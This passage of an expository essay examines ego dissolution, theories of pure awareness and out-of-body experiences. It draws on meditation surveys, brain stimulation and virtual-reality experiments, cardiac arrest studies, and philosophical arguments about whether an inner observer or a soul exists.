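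One meditator no longer knew who was breathing, because there was "only the breath without inside or outside". Another felt like an accordion that played itself, with no musician and no audience. In what Metzinger calls full-absorption episodes, people can later recall only awareness itself. He concludes that consciousness is not subjective in any deep sense. An experience always occurs in some organism, but the organism need not experience itself as the one having it.

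The survey is good evidence that people have experiences like these, but weaker evidence that the experiences are wholly without a self. It specifically sought reports of pure awareness, and most respondents were meditators, who may have learned from books and teachers that the self is an illusion. About 46 per cent called themselves spiritual but not religious or affiliated, so religious doctrine is unlikely to explain all the reports. Many descriptions also fit an expanded self better than a missing one. One person felt that they *were* the floor, the grass and the trees, and that insects were crawling through them. Another lost all sense of self while walking in a forest, except for a frightened part that made up about a fifth of the experience.

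Metzinger says that ego dissolution occurs when the epistemic agent model disappears or people stop identifying with it. This model is the brain's representation of somebody who is trying to know something, and it is active when people do mental arithmetic or listen closely to a bell fading away. But he also thinks that the model collapses whenever the mind wanders, and that people lack control over their thoughts for about two-thirds of their conscious lives. Daydreamers do not usually report that their ego has dissolved. They may still have a sense of their body and life story, and are often the main character in the daydream, so ego dissolution must involve losing more than the epistemic agent model.

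Metzinger already accepted that experience could occur without a sense of self, so this work changes his earlier view less than one might expect. But he now wants to explain consciousness by starting from the simplest experience people can have, and he treats the first-person perspective as an unnecessary detail. In *Minimal Phenomenal Experience*, Metzinger (2019) calls his proposal the ARAS-model theory, after the ascending reticular arousal system, which keeps the brain awake. According to this theory, pure awareness is the brain's representation of its own wakefulness.

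A brain that represents its own wakefulness is representing its own state. If it also uses that representation to predict and control how alert it is, the representation meets part of the definition of a self-model, even though the person experiences no self. The weaker version of claim B might therefore be consistent with Metzinger's evidence. But a model of wakefulness contains nothing about hunger, limbs or danger, so it could hardly explain flexible self-preservation, such as going to the kitchen for a painkiller.

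### The beautiful loop

In 2025 Laukkonen, Friston and Shamil Chandaria proposed a theory that also keeps a form of self-reference without requiring a self. They call it the beautiful loop, after Douglas Hofstadter's book *I Am a Strange Loop*. As Laukkonen explains, it sets three conditions for consciousness:

- **A model of reality.** The brain combines what it already believes with what its senses report into a single model of the present situation. The body, memories and the sense of being a subject are all parts of this model.
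- **Competition.** A dark shape in the doorway could be a coat or a burglar. An interpretation enters the model if the brain has enough confidence in it and it fits the rest of the model.
- **A loop.** The brain feeds the finished model back into the processes that produced it. The model therefore comes to include the fact that there is such a model, and this is supposed to explain why people know that they are experiencing something.

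The theory adds a "hyper-model" to make the loop work mathematically. This hyper-model tracks how much precision the brain gives to each level of its processing. *Awareness of being*, a paper on mindfulness and mind-wandering, calls the result "epistemic depth", the degree to which a system models its own capacity for knowing. A related proposal, *A Computational Model of Minimal Phenomenal Experience (MPE)* (2025), uses active inference to describe pure awareness as a system making inferences about its own model without representing an ego.

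*The Awareness-First Theory* groups the beautiful loop with theories based on self-modelling. That label is correct if "self-modelling" means that a model includes itself. But the beautiful loop does not require the model to include an organism with needs and abilities. If the sense of being a subject is just one of the model's contents, it could disappear while the loop continued, leaving the kind of experience Letheby describes. So the beautiful loop could be true even if claim B is false.

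Deane thinks feeling is what remains when everything else has gone, while Laukkonen thinks it is knowing. They should therefore disagree about an animal that feels pain but has no representation of its own model. The animal could be conscious on Deane's account, but it would not meet Laukkonen's third condition.

Laukkonen thinks all three conditions could be refuted, though he admits the loop is the hardest to test. His main evidence is that consciousness disappears when brain regions stop sharing information widely, both under anaesthesia and in meditators who can switch consciousness off. Global workspace theory predicts the same thing, and Laukkonen counts the overlap as an advantage because he can borrow methods others have developed. But a brain could share information widely without modelling itself. To test the loop, researchers would have to interrupt the feedback while leaving the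 sharing intact, and see whether people lost consciousness.

### Does anyone look after the body?

Ego dissolution also bears on claim A, that a self-model makes flexible self-preservation possible. If claim A is true and the drugs that cause ego dissolution really disable the self-model, we would expect people who take them to stop looking after themselves flexibly, while their reflexes and automatic regulation continue.

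Breathing and circulation continue automatically through even the most complete dissolution of the self, when people don't know that they have a body. One of Metzinger's meditators reported, "My body was breathing itself." This continued regulation is weak evidence about claim A, because it also occurs in dreamless sleep and requires no choices.

Fear of dying is more informative, because it shows that the brain still treats something as worth protecting. Several meditators connect fear with the self. One said there was no fear because the "me" was gone, and the frightened part of the walker in the forest was afraid of losing itself. This fits LeDoux's view of fear, but Pollan is again an exception. If LeDoux is right, Pollan's brain was still using a representation of him, but that representation no longer contributed to his sense of being someone.

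Needs seem to lose their urgency when the sense of self is lost. Deane's 2020 paper quotes a person for whom sensory input "was not translated into needs, feelings, or acting". Deane suggests that at the peak of the experience, the brain's most basic expectation, that it will go on existing, seems to be met unconditionally, so nothing needs to be done to meet it. A meditator in Metzinger's study sat through a scheduled break without noticing, free of pain and with no wish to "come back". This is harmless for an hour, but someone who stayed in such a state for days without help might die of thirst. These descriptions give claim A some support, because in them the loss of the self goes together with a loss of interest in what the body will need.

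Other people report having no separate self and carry on quite competently. One person felt united with the trees and the wind and became a little worried about being unable to stop the experience, but still walked back to the car and ordered a coffee on a terrace. Another could no longer tell themselves apart from a carrot they were peeling. Laukkonen thinks that even very advanced meditators still need a working model of reality, and that much of their brain's processing would look normal.

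A person who walks to a car must have some estimate of where their feet are. The brain may be able to keep a working model of the body without the experience of being a self, a possibility that Deane also mentions, and these people would then have lost only the experience. This explains the cases better than the idea that flexible behaviour does not need a self-model. Walking and peeling carrots are also well-practised skills, so neither shows what a person in this state would do in a new situation where their safety depended on planning ahead.

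Data are missing on whether people still protect themselves during ego dissolution. Letheby, Deane and Metzinger argue mainly from descriptions of experience, which are weak evidence of whether people guard an injury, remember to drink or get out of the way of a car. Deane mentions promising early results with psychedelics for phantom limb pain, but relief from chronic pain does not show how people would react to a burn during ego dissolution. They might feel it and not mind, as in pain asymbolia, or they might pull away and run for cold water. Accident statistics would be hard to interpret even if they were good, because someone on a high dose who walks into traffic may have misjudged the speed of a car rather than lost interest in staying alive. A lack of injuries in experiments would not prove much either, because staff are there to keep people safe.

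A small experiment could provide better evidence. Before giving volunteers DMT, researchers could teach them that a tone signals a harmless but unpleasant pulse of heat to one hand in ten seconds, and that moving the hand off a pad prevents it. During the session they would swap the pads, so that volunteers had to work out a new movement. People who pulled away only when the heat arrived would still have reflexes but would no longer be protecting themselves in advance. If people who later described a total loss of self worked out the new movement in time, flexible self-protection would not require an experienced self. Failure would be harder to interpret, since people on DMT may not notice the tone, so the researchers would need a comparison group on a drug that impairs attention just as much but doesn't affect the sense of self.

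## Seeing from outside the body, and whether that is an illusion

People having an out-of-body experience still feel like themselves, whereas during ego dissolution they may lose the sense of being anyone. Blanke and Thut (2006), in *Inducing out-of-body experiences*, require three features for such an experience: people feel located outside their body, seem to see the world from a raised position, and see their own body from there. Blanke and Thut quote someone who was falling asleep and suddenly seemed to be at the ceiling, looking down at their own body in bed, and a moment later was back in bed, startled and frightened. About 10 per cent of healthy people have had an out-of-body experience, usually only once or twice. They feel that they think and act from where they float, but rarely feel that they have a second body there.

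Many people have a milder version of this feeling all the time. They seem to look out from a point somewhere behind their eyes, and to own and steer a body rather than to be one. When the woman with the infected tooth walks to the kitchen, she is not mistaken about where she is, but it may still seem to her that an inner observer is going along for the ride. Someone who calls either experience an illusion could mean any of three things:

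- **Wrong location:** the person feels that they are at the ceiling, but they are in bed.
- **Constructed scene:** the view from the ceiling comes from memory and imagination, and nothing up there is sensing the room.
- **Missing observer:** there is no inner observer of the kind that seems to be there, whether at the ceiling or behind the eyes.

These can occur separately. People watching live video of themselves from a camera behind them may feel they are somewhere they are not, although everything they see is really there. A person who dreams of lying in their own bed is right about where they are, but the scene is constructed. There might be no inner observer even when someone is awake and right about everything in the room. In all three cases the experience can be real. The person quoted by Blanke and Thut did feel they were at the ceiling, even if they were actually somewhere else.

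### How a brain could work out a viewpoint

No sense organ detects where a person is looking from. The brain has to infer it, and vision provides much of the information because the appearance of a room depends on the viewpoint. Suppose an object is *X* metres to the right of the viewer, *Y* metres above eye level and *Z* metres ahead. On a flat picture of the scene it appears at

*x* = *X*/*Z*, *y* = *Y*/*Z*.

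Dividing by the depth *Z* makes distant things look small. If the viewer moves to a position *c* and turns their head, the coordinates of every object change together. A brain with a rough model of a room's layout can therefore work out from the picture the position and direction of gaze that would produce it.

Vision can mislead people into feeling that their own train is moving when the next one pulls out. So the brain also uses the inner ear, which detects gravity and the head's movements, and touch, such as the pressure of a mattress on the back. *The vestibular system* describes evidence that balance signals from the inner ear also help people imagine themselves in another position, at least when they are looking at the shape of a human body.

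Rudrauf, Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the subjective perspective of consciousness*, build a theory of consciousness on this geometry. According to their projective consciousness model, the brain combines information from all the senses into a "field of consciousness", a space always arranged in perspective around a viewpoint. The system then uses this space to choose actions by active inference. An object's apparent size helps determine how strongly it attracts or repels the system. Apparent size is inversely proportional to distance, so food two metres away looks twice as large as the same food four metres away and attracts the system more strongly.

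The viewpoint can move away from the body. In one of their simulations, an agent gets past an obstacle by imagining a better place to be. In others, agents work out what somebody else can see, or take advantage of another agent's false belief. They all use the same operation, recalculating the scene from another position. The woman with the tooth could do this in bed, picturing the kitchen from the doorway to remember which shelf the tablets are on. This gives claim A some support, because a system that can move its viewpoint in imagination can test a plan before carrying it out.

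The model also suggests that during an out-of-body experience, the brain may recalculate the scene from a point near the ceiling, as it does when people imagine how they look from above, but the person takes the result for reality. An experiment described by Blanke and Thut fits this idea. Healthy people saw drawings of a human figure, imagined themselves in its position, and judged whether its left or right hand was marked. The temporo-parietal junction, where the brain combines sight, touch and balance, was active on both sides about a third of a second after the drawing appeared. It was more active, and for longer, when the figure faced the viewers, who then had to imagine looking back towards themselves. One patient had out-of-body experiences caused by seizures in this region, and the task activated the place where her seizures began.

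But people who imagine the view from the ceiling don't normally believe they are there, so something else must go wrong. Blanke and his colleagues propose that the brain fails to match the body a person sees with the body they feel, and at the same time fails to match the space they see with signals from the inner ear. The first failure would make the body appear to be somewhere else, and the second would explain the floating and the raised viewpoint.

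Rudrauf and colleagues used their model to control small Cozmo robots. This shows that a viewpoint can guide behaviour but, as with the limping robot, it does not show that the robots experience anything.

### Misplacing a person with an electrode

The best evidence for a failure to combine the senses comes from a patient described in *Stimulating illusory own-body perceptions* (2002) by Olaf Blanke and colleagues. Doctors had placed electrodes on the right side of her brain to find the source of her epilepsy. According to Blanke and Thut, a weak current of 2.0 to 2.5 milliamperes at the right angular gyrus, part of the temporo-parietal junction, affected only her sense of balance. At 3.5 milliamperes, she felt that she was just below the ceiling, almost touching it with her back, and saw her body lying on the bed. The experience lasted two seconds, as long as the stimulation. She had never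 had such an experience before the stimulation, and repeating it produced the same experience.

Her experience also depended on where she looked. When she stared at her arms or legs under a slightly stronger current, they seemed to shorten if they were outstretched and to move if they were bent. When she closed her eyes, she felt her upper body moving towards her legs and had no out-of-body experience. This dependence on sight would be expected if the current disturbed the process that matches the seen body to the felt one, but strange if she had really left her body.

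Older cases are less clear. When the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield stimulated one patient's brain, the man cried out that he was leaving his body, but the current had also started a seizure, and nobody recorded what he saw. Another patient felt as if she were floating away and asked whether she was there.

De Ridder, Van Laere and colleagues (2007), in *Visualizing Out-of-Body Experience in the Brain*, describe a 63-year-old man without epilepsy. Surgeons had implanted electrodes over his right temporo-parietal junction to treat constant ringing in his ear. The treatment failed, but one pattern of stimulation made him feel, within a second, that he was about 50 cm behind his body and to the left. The feeling lasted 17 seconds on average, long enough for a brain scan. The researchers scanned him six times with this pattern and six times with weaker or differently timed pulses that did not cause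 the experience. When he felt out of his body, activity rose at two places near the temporo-parietal junction. The scans gave weaker evidence of changes in the precuneus, on the inner surface of the brain, and in the thalamus.

This man felt that he was behind his body but saw the room from where his eyes were, and he never saw himself from outside. His felt location was wrong and had separated from his visual viewpoint, but the scene he saw was not constructed. *Full-body illusions and minimal phenomenal selfhood* (Blanke and Metzinger, 2009) makes a similar distinction, dividing the simplest sense of self into identification with a whole body, a location in space and time, and a first-person perspective. In its weak form, this perspective is just the point from which the scene is projected. De Ridder and colleagues suggest that seeing one's own body requires stimulation further back, nearer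 the visual areas, as in Blanke's patient.

The precuneus also affects the sense of self. Scientific American's *How the Brain Creates Your Physical Sense of Self* reports that in 2018 the neurologist Josef Parvizi met a patient who felt disconnected from himself during seizures that began in the front part of this region, the anterior precuneus. Parvizi, Dian Lyu and colleagues then stimulated this area in him and in eight people whose seizures started elsewhere. *Causal evidence for the processing of bodily self in the anterior precuneus* (2023) reports that all nine experienced changes in their sense of their body or of space. They described floating, dizziness and detachment, and some compared the feeling to the effects of a psychedelic. According to Medical Xpress (2023), stimulation on the right tended to produce a pleasant feeling of floating and stimulation on the left an unpleasant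 feeling of falling, and Parvizi did not know why.

In Hamilton (2023), *Scientists have found part of the brain that triggers out-of-body experiences*, the neuroscientist Christophe Lopez suggests that this area is a hub for signals from the inner ear. The headline is too strong, because floating and detachment are only parts of an out-of-body experience. The sites that produced these sensations lay outside the default mode network but were connected to it. Lyu takes this to mean that the brain has one system for the bodily self and another for the narrative self. That would help explain why people who feel they are floating at the ceiling still know their own names.

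The patients may have been reporting what they thought the doctors wanted to hear. Henrik Ehrsson, who studies the rubber hand illusion, told Scientific American that researchers should add behavioural tests to these reports. A larger study makes it less likely that suggestion explains them. Lyu, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Mapping of Bodily Awareness and Mesoscale Circuit Organization*, collected results from 63 patients and 660 sites in the precuneus and the neighbouring cingulate cortex. They counted an effect only if it could be repeated, grew with the current, and did not occur when the doctors pretended to stimulate. About 13 per cent of the sites produced complex bodily experiences, a category that includes foreboding as well as floating and detachment. Sites only millimetres apart could produce quite different experiences or none, and patients had no way of knowing which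 site was being stimulated. Sites that produced an experience had stronger connections to the posterior insula, which represents the state of the body, than nearby sites that produced none.

Brain damage also implicates the temporo-parietal junction. *Multisensory mechanisms in temporo-parietal cortex support self-location and first-person perspective* (Ionta, Heydrich and colleagues, 2011) compared nine neurological patients who had had out-of-body experiences with eight who had hallucinated people or faces but never felt outside their bodies. In eight of the nine, the damage affected the right temporal or parietal cortex, most often where the two meet. Such patients are rare, and their brains may have reorganised around the damage. But electrodes, seizures and injuries disturb the brain in different ways, and all implicate much the same region.

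### Misplacing a person with a camera

Experimenters can also shift where healthy people feel they are located by extending the rubber hand illusion to the whole body. Two groups published methods for this in the same week of 2007.

In *Video ergo sum* (Lenggenhager, Tadi and colleagues, 2007), participants wore a headset that showed their own back as if it were two metres in front of them. When they felt an experimenter stroke their back while they watched the same strokes on the body ahead, that body felt like their own. According to Scientific American, the experimenters then moved the 14 participants away and asked them to return to where they had been standing. They stopped 24 cm too far forward on average, about an eighth of the way to the virtual body. People who saw a mannequin also drifted towards it. Those who saw a metal block drifted slightly, but not by a statistically significant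 amount.

*The Experimental Induction of Out-of-Body Experiences* (Ehrsson, 2007) describes a different illusion produced with a similar headset. Participants sat on a chair and saw their own back through two cameras placed two metres behind them. The experimenter touched the participant's chest, which was out of sight, with one rod and moved another towards a spot just below the cameras, where the chest of someone sitting there would be. Participants reported feeling that they were sitting behind themselves. On a scale from −3 to +3, 18 participants rated this feeling 2.1 on average when the rods moved at the same time and 0.5 when they alternated.

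Ehrsson then swung a hammer at the spot below the cameras. In 12 people, skin conductance rose more after matched touches than after alternating ones, and anxiety ratings were higher (4.3 out of 10 compared with 2.6). They might have learned to expect a touch whenever something approached the cameras, so Ehrsson tested another 11 people with matched touches on their real shoulder, in full view. This kept the touches synchronised but weakened the illusion, and the reaction to the hammer was weaker too. The criticism that the rubber hand illusion may result from suggestion also applies here.

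In Lenggenhager's version, people identify with the body they see. In Ehrsson's, they see their body from behind and identify with a place where no body is visible, which is closer to a real out-of-body experience. It still differs in that participants firmly denied having floated from their body to the cameras, and they were watching live video of a real room. Both experiments make people mislocate themselves, but cameras supply the scene, so neither explains how a patient comes to see a room from the ceiling with no camera there.

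Ionta and colleagues came closer to reproducing the change of viewpoint. They had 22 healthy people lie on their backs in a brain scanner while a robot stroked each person's back. Video goggles showed the back of a virtual body, filmed from above, being stroked either in time with the robot or out of time. Half the participants felt that they were looking up at a body above them. The other half felt that they were looking down at a body below, although they knew they were lying on their backs.

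The researchers explain this by differences in how far people trust their eyes and their sense of balance. An example with invented numbers shows how this could divide a group. Suppose the picture is six times as probable if a person is facing down as if they are facing up, while signals from the inner ear and the mattress favour facing up by a factor of four. If both directions were equally likely beforehand, the odds of facing down are 6 to 4, a probability of 0.6. For someone with a sharper sense of balance, the inner ear and mattress might favour facing up by a factor of ten, which would lower the probability of facing down to 0.375. If each brain settled on the more probable direction, the first person would feel they were above the virtual body looking down, and the second would feel they were below it looking up. Averaging the two directions would make no sense, because the result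 would be horizontal, which neither the picture nor the balance signals support.

To measure how high up people felt, the researchers asked them to imagine dropping a ball and estimate how long it would take to land. Those who felt they were looking up estimated 1,071 milliseconds with matched strokes and 991 with mismatched ones. Those who felt they were looking down estimated 1,047 and 1,138. Matched strokes therefore shifted where both groups felt they were towards the virtual body, upwards for the first group and downwards for the second. Only the differences between the estimates are meaningful, because a ball that fell for 1,071 milliseconds would have started more than five metres up. When participants saw the moving rod without a body, the timing of the strokes made no significant difference.

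Activity at the temporo-parietal junction followed the same pattern and was lower when people felt higher up, although on the right side the effect was only a trend in the group looking down. No other area matched the changes in felt location. Suggestion could explain the ball-dropping times, because participants might have guessed that matched strokes should pull them towards the body. It is much harder to see why anyone would guess that they should feel face down. In *A causal role for the right angular gyrus*, researchers stimulated this region through the scalp during a full-body illusion, and participants felt further out of their bodies and became worse at telling their own perspective from other people's.

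The hammer experiment is the most relevant to self-preservation. As with the rubber hand, people reacted according to where their brains estimated their bodies to be, although this time the danger was two metres from their real bodies. The illusions don't contradict claim B, because the brain still represents a self but puts it in the wrong place.

### Reports from cardiac arrest

Experiments with electrodes and cameras show that the brain can produce a false sense of where a person is, but not that every out-of-body experience happens this way. The main evidence that some don't comes from people whose hearts stopped. Some later say they watched their own resuscitation from above, and describe what the staff did. If they had accurately seen something that no one could see, hear or guess from the bed, their view of the room could not have been only a construction by the brain.

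An accurate description of a resuscitation does not establish that the patient saw it from outside the body. Patients may hear the staff talking, see the room before or after the cardiac arrest, know from films what resuscitation looks like, or learn details from relatives. They may also have been conscious for part of the time. *Lapses of the Heart* notes that chest compressions keep some blood flowing to the brain and that coordinated brain activity can continue briefly after circulation stops. According to *The dying-moment dream hypothesis*, the AWARE II study found organised brain waves in some patients as late as 35 to 60 minutes into resuscitation.

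The critical-care doctor Sam Parnia and colleagues designed the AWARE studies partly to exclude ordinary sources of information. In the first study, hospitals mounted high shelves in some rooms and put pictures on top, where only someone near the ceiling could see them. *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest* reports that 140 of the 2,060 patients survived. Among those interviewed, 39 per cent felt they had been aware but had no specific memories, 9 per cent had an experience typical of near-death reports, and 2 per cent recalled seeing and hearing the resuscitation.

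That 2 per cent was two people, and neither had been resuscitated in a room with a shelf, so the pictures could not test their accounts. One was too ill for a full interview. The other said he had watched from a corner of the ceiling, and he correctly described a member of staff and the automatic voice of a defibrillator. Parnia and colleagues estimated from the machine's timing that he had been aware for up to three minutes. His case is striking and the strongest in the study, but he could have heard the defibrillator from the bed, and the researchers could not independently check what he might have glimpsed or reconstructed.

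In AWARE II, staff put a tablet computer that displayed pictures near the patient's head and played the names of three fruits through headphones. Of 567 patients, 53 survived and 28 gave interviews. Eleven had memories suggesting consciousness, and six of these described a typical near-death experience. Nobody identified the picture, but one person identified the fruits.

The study was far too small to refute accurate vision from outside the body, though sceptics often treat it as a refutation. Suppose that 2 per cent of survivors saw the room from above, as the first study might suggest, and that all of them would notice and remember the picture. The chance of finding none of them among 28 people is 0.98²⁸, or about 57 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one, researchers would need to interview about 149 survivors, which would take roughly 3,000 cardiac arrests at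 the rate in AWARE II. So the failure is hardly evidence against such vision, though it isn't evidence for it either. The one correct answer about the fruits suggests at most that a patient's brain can take in sounds during resuscitation, and it could also have been a guess.

People who believe in such vision might add that a person watching doctors try to save them has little reason to look at a picture. That is reasonable, but if believers use it to explain every failure, no hidden target can count against their view. A better study would put the target where patients often say they look, such as on a staff member's chest, visible only from above, and would decide beforehand what counts as a match. Repeated matches well above chance would show that the scene was not just constructed. They would not settle whether an immaterial observer had seen it, because information could conceivably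 have reached the brain by an unknown route.

Researchers disagree about how much physiology can explain. In *A neuroscientific model of near-death experiences*, Martial, Fritz and colleagues (2025) treat these episodes as a state in which people are conscious but disconnected from their surroundings. According to The Washington Post's *When patients see the line between life and death*, they drew on about 300 papers and linked typical features, such as seeing one's body, moving through a tunnel and feeling at peace, to specific changes in the brain. The name of their model, NEPTUNE, refers to evolution and psychology as well as neurophysiology.

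Bruce Greyson and Marieta Pehlivanova, of the University of Virginia, published a long critique. According to Cardeña, they admire the work but conclude that it leaves gaps and conflicts with some observations. Their examples, according to UVA Health's *New model fails to explain near-death experiences, scientists say*, include features of spontaneous out-of-body experiences, such as seeing from outside the body and continuing to see with closed eyes. Blanke's patient partly supports this objection, since closing her eyes ended the experience. But she did see her body from the ceiling, so electrical stimulation can produce a view from outside. People also see vividly with closed eyes when they dream, so seeing with closed eyes is less of a problem for a physiological explanation than Greyson and Pehlivanova suggest.

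Their complaint about a lack of data is stronger. Nobody has recorded activity at the temporo-parietal junction of a patient who was having an out-of-body experience during cardiac arrest, so the model relies on extrapolation from epilepsy, drugs and experiments on healthy people. In their *Reply to 'Perils and pitfalls of near-death experience research'* (2025), which answers a different critic, Martial and colleagues agree that researchers should not reduce such complex experiences too readily. But a gap in a physiological explanation is not evidence that something left the body. That claim needs positive evidence, which tests with hidden targets have not yet produced.

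### Where the idea of a soul might come from

In a 2005 essay, Metzinger argued that out-of-body experiences gave rise to the idea of a soul. A person who wakes from one seems to have learned that they can leave their body, see and think without it, and return. Before anyone knew about the brain, the natural explanation was that people contain something light and mobile that can separate from the body. Metzinger pointed out that many old words for the soul or spirit, such as the Greek *pneuma* and the Latin *spiritus*, originally meant breath or wind. On his account, traditional beliefs about the soul accurately describe a real kind of experience but explain it wrongly.

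Blanke and Thut note that most of the world's cultures have descriptions of out-of-body experiences, as one would expect if Metzinger's account were right. But nobody can trace a prehistoric belief to its source, and the idea of the soul could have come from elsewhere. The anthropologist Edward Tylor thought that people inferred the soul from dreams, in which they travel while others see them asleep, and from the difference between a living body and a corpse. Dreams are also far more common than out-of-body experiences. Metzinger's proposal is therefore plausible as part of the history of the idea, but even if the belief did begin in a mistake, that would not show it to be false.

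The theory also has to explain why people who have never had an out-of-body experience feel like observers inside their bodies. Werner (2011), in *Consciousness Viewed in the Framework of Brain Phase Space Dynamics*, reports that Metzinger compares the brain, with its transparent model of the world, to a flight simulator. Metzinger adds that this simulator also generates its pilot, so the pilot is part of the simulation rather than someone sitting in the cockpit.

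### The inner observer as a guess

The physicist and AI researcher Steven Byrnes tries to explain why the pilot seems so obvious. His account, as described in Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review*, begins with pictures that people can see in two ways, such as a dancer who seems to turn clockwise or anticlockwise. The screen shows only changing pixels. The brain guesses what they represent, and the person sees the guess. When the guess changes, the dancer appears to reverse direction, and she still seems to turn even to someone who knows she is only pixels.

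Byrnes thinks the brain makes guesses about its own activity in the same way. When the woman with the tooth decides to get up, thoughts of the cold, the tablets and the coming pain compete until one pattern prevails and sets off the movement. Her brain summarises this as "I thought about it and decided to get up". Byrnes calls the "I" in this summary the homunculus, an inner person who has the thoughts and makes the decisions. He calls such a summary an intuitive self-model. It describes mental life rather than the body's needs, so it is narrower than the self-model in claim A.

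This guess is useful because it separates actions that result from a person's own deliberation from those that do not, so someone whose arm jerks in a seizure can truthfully say that they didn't move it. But Byrnes suggests that in hypnosis or spirit possession, people switch to a model in which the hypnotist or the spirit causes their actions, much as the dancer seems to switch direction. Relaxation, strong expectations and hours of ritual weaken the evidence for the usual model. He explains some cases of ego dissolution similarly. When a drug makes thoughts follow one another chaotically, the idea that somebody is directing them no longer fits.

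The best evidence for his view is that people disagree about where the homunculus is. In some cultures it seems to be in the heart or belly rather than the head. According to the review, experienced meditators say they can move it to any of these places, or outside the body. If people directly perceived an inner observer, they should agree on its location. The everyday observer and the one at the ceiling in an out-of-body experience might then be the same guess with a different location.

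The comparison with the dancer is limited because both ways of seeing her fit the pixels equally well, whereas "I moved my arm" fits the facts better than "a spirit moved my arm", since the person's own brain moved it. No one has shown that the change in trance is a perceptual flip, either. A hypnotised person might simply go along with what the audience expects. The review comes close to this explanation when it describes how awkward it is to refuse to jump on stage. Researchers could investigate by asking people entering a trance to press a button whenever their feeling of control changed. A sudden change in most of them would fit Byrnes's account, and a gradual fading would count against it.

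### Somebody has to be fooled

A common objection to all such theories is that an illusion requires someone to have it. If it seems to the woman that she is an observer, there must be someone to whom it seems so. The review invites this objection by saying that lower brain areas "show" "us" their guesses, though it acknowledges the problem by putting both words in inverted commas. Descartes drew a stronger conclusion from a similar thought. He could doubt that he had a body but not that he was thinking, so he inferred that he was a thinking thing distinct from any body.

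The inference fails as it stands, because what someone can doubt depends on what they know. A person may doubt that a masked man is their brother even when he is. Likewise, Descartes could doubt that he had a body even if he was his body. Modern dualists such as Richard Swinburne argue from possibility instead. They say it seems coherent to suppose that a person could continue to exist without a body, and that if this is possible, the person cannot simply be the body. Out-of-body experiences make the supposition vivid, since people who have had one know what it would be like. But imagining existence without a body does not show that it is possible, and everyone who has described an out-of-body experience had a body, and had a working brain by the time they described it.

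Galen Strawson holds that an experience cannot exist without an experiencer, just as a dent cannot exist without a surface. He thinks the experiencer is a physical thing rather than a soul, and that it may last no longer than a single stretch of experience. This conflicts with Metzinger's claim that there are only organisms and their self-models, but less than it first appears, because Strawson agrees that nobody finds a lasting inner person when they look for one. But he insists that experience is always *for* something, which is close to the for-me-ness that Zahavi and Kriegel defend. Metzinger can reply that an experience belongs to an organism in the way digestion does, and that nothing further inside the organism needs to receive it.

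Philosophers such as Eric Olson go further than that reply and say that the organism *is* the subject. According to this view, called animalism, "I" refers to a human animal. The observer exists, and people are wrong only when they think it is something inside the animal. So the woman with the tooth does see the stairs, because she is the animal climbing them. Blanke's patient seemed to look down from the ceiling, but she was on the bed the whole time, and the person she saw below was the one having the experience.

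Metzinger could accept nearly all of this, because animalists also deny that there is a self inside the organism. He disagrees with them about whether to say that there are no selves or that selves are animals, and no brain scan could settle that. The dispute with dualists is more substantial, because they believe in an observer that could in principle survive without a brain. Verified sightings from the ceiling would therefore matter much more to them than to Strawson or Olson.
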